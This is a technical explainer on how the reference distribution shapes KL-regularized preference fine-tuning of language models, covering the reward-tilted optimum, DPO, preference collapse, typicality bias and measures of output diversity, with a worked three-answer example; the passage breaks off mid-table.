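# Choosing the reference distribution in KL-regularized preference fine-tuning

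## What does the reference model do in preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers use human judgements about which response is better to change what the model writes. The usual objective combines a reward, which is high for responses that people tend to prefer, with a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from a fixed distribution over responses, called the reference or anchor. In most cases, the reference is a frozen copy of the model from just before the preference stage. The penalty keeps training stable, but the reference also partly determines which responses the finished model gives and how evenly it spreads probability among equally good responses.

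### From pretraining to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, but continuing text is different from doing what a user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the pretrained model GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more story requests.

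Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap by continuing the training on example responses. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to about 13,000 prompts as the first step in building OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the next stage, preference training, labelers compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y).

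The step from comparisons to numbers needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either of two responses with equal rewards, and about a 73% chance of preferring one whose reward is higher by 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labelers' choices most probable. Because these probabilities depend only on differences in reward, adding the same constant to every response's reward for a given prompt doesn't change them.

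### The penalized objective and its solution

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy, written π. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses sampled from the policy, π_ref is the reference, and β is the penalty strength. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. This direction of the divergence goes by the name of reverse KL. It is large where the policy gives substantial probability to responses that are rare under the reference, and a response that the policy never produces adds nothing to it. The estimate is simple to compute, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes: sample a response from the policy, score its tokens under both models, and subtract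 one total log-probability from the other.

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate. It puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A model that can write only one thing would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not solve the problem.

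With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Taking −β outside the whole expression turns the objective into −β times the average of log π − log π_ref − r/β. The last two terms combine into the logarithm of π_ref exp(r/β), which is nearly a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), makes it one:

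π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) stated the formula for π* in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first work to apply the method to large pretrained language models. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π* a "reward-tilted reference", obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference by exp(r/β) and renormalizing. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

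Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The first two are correct and have reward 1; the third is wrong and has reward 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.39 before renormalizing, so the optimal policy's probabilities are about 0.732, 0.261 and 0.007. The table compares this policy with some others.

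| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Optimal policy | 0.732, 0.261, 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.030 | 0.978 |
| Even split over correct answers | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.911 |
| First answer only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.822 |
| Second answer only | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.307 |

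Splitting probability evenly between the two correct answers scores lower than a model with no preference training, even though the split never produces the wrong answer and the two correct answers are equally good. The optimum removes most of the wrong answer's probability and keeps the two correct answers at the reference model's ratio of 2.8 to 1.

The penalty strength, β, controls how far the reward can move probability. At β = 5 the wrong answer would have a probability of 0.041, while at β = 0.1 its probability would be about two in a million. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short.

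Training only approximates the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, which longer training largely closed. A limited model class can cause a gap that is harder to close. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with tiny bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the previous one. For all eight random base models, optimization pushed the share of valid outputs towards 1 while entropy fell towards 0. The bigram class includes policies much closer to the target distribution than the ones training produced. The formula therefore describes what an unrestricted policy would converge to, and a real run can end up more concentrated.

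### Direct preference optimization

Fitting a reward model and then sampling from the policy throughout training is expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both steps by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

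The sum Z(x) is intractable, since it runs over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a statement about human choices that mentions only the policy and the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy π to the comparison data by minimizing the average of

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

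where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l the one the labeler rejected.

The reference appears here as the denominator in two ratios, one for each response. The loss depends on how far the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one relative to the reference, not on their absolute probabilities. When training starts with the policy equal to the reference, both ratios are 1 and the implied chance of preferring y_w is 50% for every pair. Each pair's influence on the policy then depends on how badly the implied rewards misorder it. In the three-answer example, suppose the first answer is preferred and the third is rejected. At the optimum, their log ratios are about 0.044 and −1.956, a difference of 2. Multiplying this by β = 0.5 recovers the true reward gap of 1.

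The reference terms also combine into a single number per pair, β log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]. This is the margin that the policy's own β-scaled log-ratio must exceed before the policy counts as preferring y_w under the loss. For the same two answers, the margin is 1.32. If the reference had made the wrong answer more likely, the margin would be negative, and a policy could satisfy the comparison while still producing the wrong answer more often than the right one.

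DPO never samples from the policy, so the reference acts only through the responses in the dataset. This is one reason to be careful with the common claim that DPO and reward-model training are the same. They share an optimum in theory, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match as conditional on an implicit assumption. The data also constrain the choice of reference. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model that generated the responses when they have it. Otherwise, they train a substitute on the preferred responses so that the reference is at least close to the distribution behind the data.

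### Spread and likelihood

The KL penalty is often described as a force for diversity, which is half true. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the relevant identity as a lemma:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) log π_ref(y | x).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is largest when probability is spread evenly. The other term, the negative cross-entropy, is the average log-likelihood of the policy's responses under the reference. A policy would maximize this term by always giving the reference's most likely response. The penalty therefore favors both spreading probability and giving responses that are likely under the reference, with the same weight β on each.

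In the example, the conformity term is 0.5 × log 0.70 = −0.178 for the first answer and 0.5 × log 0.25 = −0.693 for the second. Two answers with equal reward thus differ by 0.515 in the full objective, more than half the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Despite this difference, the entropy term keeps the policy from giving the first answer all the probability. If the reference were uniform, the conformity term would be constant and the penalty would reduce to an entropy bonus.

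Early work stressed the entropy term of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues list "entropy bonus" among the penalty's purposes, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write that it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes further and derives a guarantee that if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, so mode collapse cannot occur. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak because a probability of two in a million would satisfy it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues nearly the opposite, because the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the shape of the target distribution. The penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms do different jobs, so they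 need not have the same weight, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes a method that sets their weights separately.

### A new reference is a new reward

Suppose a developer replaces π_ref with some other distribution μ and leaves the reward alone. The quantity that the policy maximizes on average is now r − β log(π/μ). Adding and subtracting β log π_ref rewrites it as

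[r + β log(μ/π_ref)] − β log(π/π_ref).

Wherever both distributions give positive probability, changing the reference from π_ref to μ is equivalent to keeping π_ref and adding β log(μ/π_ref) to the reward for each response. This raises the reward for responses that are more likely under μ than under π_ref and lowers it for those that are less likely. *ShiQ* (2025) reaches a similar result at the token level. In its version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next, β log π_ref is added to the reward.

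Suppose μ is a second model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With β = 0.5, the optimum becomes 0.484, 0.484 and 0.033. The two correct answers are now equally likely, but the wrong answer is more than four times as likely as it was in the optimum under the old reference. This happens because using μ is equivalent to keeping the old reference and setting the rewards to 0.72 and 1.24 for the correct answers and 0.69 for the wrong one. A developer who wrote those rewards into a reward function would have to justify giving 0.69 to an error, but changing the reference has the same effect without making that reward explicit.

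No reference is therefore neutral. Making some responses more likely under the reference has the same effect as adding a reward bonus for them, and β scales that bonus. Halving β halves the bonus but leaves the original reward unchanged, so the same change of reference matters less when the penalty is weak.

### Which references early work used

Ziegler and colleagues built their reference models from GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a corpus of books for two tasks in which the policy continued fiction in a given style, but not for summarization. In every case they also divided the logits (the scores that determine token probabilities) by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5 to improve sample quality, which made each reference more concentrated than the model it came from. Their reasoning reflects the equivalence between reference and reward, since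 labelers on the style tasks judged only style and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance to the topic.

Stiennon and colleagues moved to a supervised reference, a model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They also wanted the policy to stay near this reference because the reward model had seen only certain kinds of output in training, and its scores for very different outputs might mean little. InstructGPT likewise used a per-token penalty measured from the supervised model, but performance still fell on several public language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by adding a term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text. According to Lambert's book, the reference is now most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

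### Verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often used for mathematics and programming, developers replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, but the rest of the mathematics stays the same. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the same objective and derives the same optimum, with the untrained base model as the reference. *CLIPO* (2026) describes the policy's initial checkpoint as the usual reference, but omits the KL penalty from its own analysis. The three-answer example already uses this kind of reward. Its optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), raising them from 19 to 1 to about 140 to 1.

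The shared formula depends on training following the gradient of the objective, which common software often fails to do. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the two usual ways of inserting a KL estimate, which are to subtract it from the reward or to add it to the loss, as in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for reasoning models. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives an unbiased gradient. Adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. GRPO uses a lower-variance estimate in the loss, whose gradient weights each token by the ratio of reference to policy probability. On average this matches the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, computed token by token, which penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to tokens that are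 likely under the reference.

Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics to test whether the difference matters. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss made training unstable, and putting the lower-variance estimate in the reward made it collapse. GRPO's version was stable despite its bias, but the unbiased version produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Two runs with the same reference and β can therefore be pulled towards the reference in different ways.

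## Does the fine-tuned model inherit the reference's concentration?

Dividing the optimal policy's formula for a response y₁ by the same formula for another response y₂ cancels the sum Z(x), and taking logarithms leaves

log[π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)] = log[π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β.

This ratio identity is the main tool of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The first term on the right depends only on the reference, and the second is the reward difference divided by the penalty strength. In the three-answer example, the first answer is 14 times as likely as the wrong one under the reference, and at β = 0.5 the reward gap of 1 raises that ratio to about 103.

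### What follows from the ratio identity

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term drops out of their probability ratio, so their ratio at the optimum equals their ratio under the reference. The two correct answers in the example stay at 2.8 to 1 whether β is 5, 0.5 or 0.001. A developer therefore can't change the optimal balance between equally rewarded answers by lowering β. Equal rewards are normal when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer scores 1. The optimum then has exactly the same concentration among correct answers as the reference. If the reference makes one valid proof a thousand times as likely as another, the optimum does too.

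When two answers are equally likely under the reference, their relative likelihood after fine-tuning depends only on their reward difference divided by β, so a small β magnifies small differences. With β = 0.001, a value in common use, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means that only 52.5% of labelers prefer the higher-reward answer.

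In the remaining cases, the two terms can favor different answers. A rarer answer becomes more likely than a more common one only if its extra reward exceeds β times the log ratio of their reference probabilities. In the example, the second correct answer would need an extra reward of 0.515 at β = 0.5 but only 0.001 at β = 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests this condition with a policy that can represent any distribution over 100 tokens. One token had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had reward 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's most likely token did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

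Tuning β to the break-even point is not a practical way to get diversity, since each pair of answers has its own break-even point. Neither answer is more than ten times as likely as the other only if the reward difference is within 2.3β of break-even, which is 0.0023 at β = 0.001. Learned reward models are far less precise than that. Small errors in the reward model can therefore determine which of several good answers is most likely when the penalty is weak, while the reference usually determines this under a strong penalty. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called MARA, adjusts the rewards of good answers so that they all break even.

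People usually care about kinds of answers more than exact wordings, and the identity extends to groups. For two groups of responses A and B,

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [average of exp(r/β) in A / average of exp(r/β) in B],

where the averages weight each response by its probability under the reference. If every response in both groups has the same reward, the groups keep the reference's ratio. Otherwise, a small β lets a few high-scoring responses carry a whole group. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference, every response in A has reward 0.9, and 1% of B has reward 1 while the rest has 0.5. At β = 0.01, group B ends up about 220 times as likely as A, and nearly all of its probability goes to that 1%.

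### Why changing the direction of the KL does not remove the problem

People often suggest penalizing the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the reverse, but the idea comes from fitting distributions that are too simple to match their target. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. A sufficiently flexible model can match the target under either divergence. In preference fine-tuning, changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target itself.

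Equal rewards preserve the reference's ratio for a very broad class of penalties. Take any penalty of the form β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with f strictly convex. This family, the f-divergences, includes both directions of KL. When all the probabilities are positive, setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ,

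where λ is the same for every response to the prompt. The factor π(y)/π_ref(y) thus depends on a response only through its reward, so training multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same amount. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, likewise conclude that no f-divergence removes the influence of the reference.

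For forward KL, f(u) = −log u and the optimum is π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)). In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the two correct answers have probabilities 0.724 and 0.259, so their ratio is still 2.8 to 1. The wrong answer has probability 0.017, more than twice its probability under the reverse KL penalty.

Forward KL softens the effect of unequal rewards, but the effect is still severe. If the reference makes two answers equally likely, again with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse one keeps about 0.5% of the probability, so the ratio is 200 to 1 instead of 10⁴³ to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound for strategies, or ways of solving a problem. If the best strategy has probability ν under the reference and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, it receives at least 1 − ε of the probability whenever Δ/β ≥ (1 −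 ν)/ε. A strategy that starts at 20% therefore reaches 99% once the gap is 80 times β, or 0.08 at β = 0.001. GRPO's usual KL term already pulls roughly in the forward direction, so developers of reasoning models have often applied this supposed remedy without intending to.

### Preference collapse

Diversity can also mean representing disagreement. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the split in people's preferences, so that if 70% of people prefer one of two answers, that answer gets 70% of the pair's probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires a policy proportional to exp(r). The optimal policy under KL regularization is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), which matches only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform over the responses.

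At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two answers are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds in people's preferences. Suppose 30% of people prefer y₁ and 70% prefer y₂, while the reference gives y₁ 99% of the pair's probability. The odds for y₁ are then 99 × 3/7 ≈ 42, so the optimal policy gives 97.7% of the pair's probability to the answer that most people like less. This happens even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards one side's preferences. They also say that stopping training early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the training target is itself biased.

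A weak KL penalty distorts the split in preferences even when the reference is neutral. At β = 0.01, a 51–49 split becomes 98–2 at the optimum. The reference is therefore only one reason a fine-tuned model may fail to represent a minority view.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real references are in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They used one fifth of a public preference dataset for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for the reward model and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated the reference's probability for one as a share of its total for the pair. These shares clustered near 0 and 1, whereas the reward model's preferences for the same pairs were spread much more evenly. After standard training at β = 1, the average KL divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and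 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Their regularizer, which leaves out the reference for responses to which the reference gives high probability, lowered these figures to 1.57 and 0.68.

These measurements are weaker evidence of concentration than they appear to be. Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suspect response length, since the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token. If a model gives every token it writes a probability of one half, a 50-token response is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely as a 100-token one. But there are also 2⁵⁰ times as many 100-token responses, so the model could write long answers as often as short ones. So even a very diverse model can have extreme probability ratios between two particular responses. Whether a model is limited to a few ideas depends on the probabilities of groups of responses. The ratios do show that the reward can do little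 to change which of two such responses is more likely, since at β = 1 the longer one would need an extra reward of about 35.

### How typicality bias amplifies the reference

So far the reward has been independent of the reference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in preference data it is not, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They cite psychological work on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have met often, and on processing fluency, in which text that is easy to read seems truer and better. They call the resulting tendency typicality bias and use the log-probability under a pretrained model as a stand-in for familiarity:

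r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + κ log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, κ is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) × π_ref^(κ/β) × a constant, and hence

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + κ/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

The reference now enters twice, through the penalty and through the labelers' taste. Any positive κ makes the exponent larger than 1, which widens every probability ratio between equally good answers. With κ = β the exponent is 2, so the example's ratio of 2.8 becomes 2.8² = 7.84. At β = 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.886, 0.113 and 0.0006, compared with 0.732, 0.261 and 0.007 without the bias. The wrong answer loses probability because it is unusual as well as wrong, and the second correct answer loses more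 than half of its share only because it is unusual. Lowering β widens the ratio between equally good answers further, whereas without the bias β had no effect on it.

To estimate κ, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicted the more helpful response from the difference in log-likelihood under a base model, their measure of typicality. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference went from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for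 correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

These numbers need to be rescaled before they go into the exponent, because the regression used the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03, not the 6.7 that comes from inserting 0.57 directly. At β = 0.001, it would be about 3.9, which is still a strong amplification. When responses differ in length, no single exponent describes the effect.

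Some of the measured κ may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing rather than bias, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and a base model also gives higher probability to clear, coherent text. Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, but most of these datasets lack separate correctness scores, so the test could not hold quality fixed. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the datasets. There is good evidence that preferred responses tend to be more typical, but much weaker evidence on how much of this is bias and how much it sharpens a policy at realistic values of β.

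Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem, since a larger dataset would only give a more accurate estimate of the same biased preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference training and contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, which showed no built-in tendency to raise or lower diversity in its experiments. Supervised models were less or more diverse than the data they imitated, depending on the model and dataset.

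Replacing the reference would not remove typicality bias either. Suppose familiarity follows a pretrained model b while the penalty uses a different reference μ. The optimal policy is then proportional to μ × b^(κ/β) × exp(r_true/β). If μ made the two correct answers equally likely and κ = β, the first would still be 2.8 times as likely as the second under the optimal policy, because the reward would still include the bias.

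### Why training can collapse further than the optimum

The analysis so far describes the exact optimum, and real models can end up more concentrated. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. By the ratio identity, the optimum would keep the two numbers in the ratio they had among the base model's correctly formatted answers. Runs that ended on 2 are even further from the optimum, because they reversed the base model's preference between two equally rewarded answers.

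Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such collapse to the way gradient training distributes its updates. They analyze a simplified policy that picks a final outcome directly, with a score for each outcome and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. Let a_i be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under gradient ascent on expected reward in continuous time, the score of outcome i changes at the rate p_i a_i, so

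d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The probability p_i multiplies the update because a policy learns from an outcome in proportion to how often it produces that outcome. Two correct answers have the same positive advantage, but the more common one receives the larger update, so its lead grows and its next update is larger still. A tie could persist in principle, but random initialization or sampling noise would break it.

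If we start from the reference probabilities in the three-answer example and follow this equation without a penalty, the ratio between the correct answers rises as the wrong answer becomes less likely. It goes from 2.8 to about 5.6 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.7%, its level at the optimum for β = 0.5, and reaches about 13 when the wrong answer is at 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential. With a reward of 0 or 1, the ratio still grows without limit, but more slowly than that, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as errors disappear.

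They also tested GRPO without a pretrained model, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one region. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the sampled group, the policy covered all four regions and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

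A KL penalty opposes this feedback but, according to Sinha and colleagues, does no more than that. For a policy that can take any distribution, opposing it is enough in the long run, because the penalized objective has a single optimum and the ascent eventually converges to it. But the pull towards the optimum weakens as β decreases. At β = 0.001, a policy that gives only the first correct answer scores 0.0003 less than one that gives both in the reference's proportions. That difference is hard to detect amid the noise in sampled rewards, and training usually stops long before such a small force could restore a lost answer.

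Limits on what the network can represent, as in the bigram experiments, add to the problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on being correct, which in the three-answer example means probabilities of 0.737, 0.263 and 0. Every policy that is always correct has an expected reward of 1, so the KL penalty is needed to select this one, but it only decides between equally correct policies. A network that cannot represent the conditioned reference can only approximate it, and a small β gives correctness far more weight than matching the reference's proportions.

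The paper gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them close to the base model's proportions. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective. If these were the only two policies the network could represent, lowering β past that point would raise the share of valid outputs by five percentage points but lose most of the diversity.

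A strong KL penalty can preserve a broad reference's diversity in the trained model, but the resulting loss in performance varies. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with penalty coefficients (β) from 0.001 to 0.3, using the initial policy as the reference. On the PantryPlan task, the initial policy had a diversity score of 0.91. The policy trained at β = 0.3 scored 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. A method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training scored 0.557 for diversity and solved 79.7%.

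On a second task, MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty had a diversity score of only 0.099 and solved 20.7% of problems in eight attempts, while the model trained with replay scored 0.039 and solved 81.6%. A strong penalty might hold back learning on hard problems because it limits how far the optimal policy can move from the initial model. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.3, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of at most e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28. A problem that the initial model solves once in a thousand attempts would reach a success rate of only about 2.7%.

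### Non-zero probability and diversity

For language models, the guarantee that the optimum gives every response some probability adds almost nothing, because the softmax at the output already gives every token a positive probability. Even a model that nearly always tells the same joke gives every other joke some probability. In the toy case above, the concentrated policy puts 88% on one output and at least 1% on each of the others.

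Users care about how many samples they need before they see a different answer. At the three-answer optimum for β = 0.5, the less common correct answer has a probability of 0.261 and appears at least once in eight samples 91% of the time. With typicality bias at κ = β, its probability is 0.113, and the chance of seeing it in eight samples falls to 62%. At a probability of 0.001, that chance would be 0.8%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore counts a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

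Zhang and colleagues give an example of a model that could still produce varied responses after fine-tuning but almost never did under ordinary sampling. When asked five times for a joke about cars, the model gave the same joke about a flat tire every time. When asked instead for several jokes with a probability for each, it produced five different ones. Across their creative writing tasks, this kind of prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without retraining.

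### Inherited, amplified and new concentration

For two answers of equal true quality, the log ratio of their probabilities in a trained model is the sum of three parts: the log ratio under the reference, the part that typicality bias adds through the reward, and a remainder. Suppose the reference gives the first of two correct answers 2.8 times as often as the second, and the trained model gives it 50 times as often. With κ = β, the factor of 50 breaks down into 2.8 × 2.8 × 6.4. The model inherited the first 2.8 from the reference, typicality bias added the second, and the remaining 6.4 comes from errors in the reward model or from the training process itself.

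A different reference directly changes only the inherited factor. Raising β or correcting the preference data reduces the amplification, and a more accurate reward model or a different update rule can reduce the new factor. In the example, even if the reference gave the two answers equal probability, the fine-tuned model's ratio would be about 18 to 1 if the other two factors stayed the same.

The inherited part is the easiest to measure, since it only requires estimating how often the reference gives each kind of answer. Separating amplification from new concentration is harder because it depends on κ, whose size is uncertain. But if the trained model mostly gives the answer that was rarer under the reference, and that answer is neither better nor more typical, then neither inheritance nor typicality bias can explain the concentration.

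## How concentrated are the models that serve as references?

The exact optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference. If the reference nearly always gives one of them, diversity is limited before preference training begins. How concentrated a real reference looks depends on the measure and the sampling temperature. A model that repeats one idea can look diverse if the measure only captures differences in wording, and a model with many ideas can look repetitive when sampled at a low temperature.

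### What each measure counts

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token. Averaging it over a response and exponentiating gives the branching factor, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses as the effective number of plausible next steps. Averaging can hide important choices. Suppose a model picks one of eight equally likely plots with its first token and has no choice after that. Its branching factor is 8^(1/10) ≈ 1.23 for a 10-token story and 8^(1/100) ≈ 1.02 for a 100-token story, although there are eight possible stories at either length. A model that picks between two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 positions has a branching factor of 2, but all 2¹⁰⁰ of its responses mean the same thing.

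Ratios between the probabilities of whole responses avoid the averaging, but differences in length can make them extreme even in a diverse model. A more direct method is to sample several responses and check how often two match. The chance of a match, called the collision probability, is the sum of the squared probabilities, and its reciprocal is an effective number of answers. In the three-answer example, the reference's collision probability is 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555, which gives 1.80 effective answers. Long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers usually compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. They report either the average distance between embeddings or the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar responses.

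Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@16 of almost 1, while a model that always solves the same half of the problems stays at 0.5 for any k. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) calls the gain from extra samples functional diversity. But pass@k can't distinguish a model with one reliable method from one with five. Response length affects pass@k mainly when a token limit cuts off long attempts.

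These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which each route used words from one category, such as birds or fruits, so they could count strategies exactly by counting the categories that appeared in 64 samples. Token entropy tracked neither this count nor the gain from extra samples. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise reports that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and output diversity differently.

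### How temperature changes the comparison

Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. The table shows the chance that two samples differ under each of three invented distributions over single-token answers.

| Distribution | Chance of different answers at T = 1 | At T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
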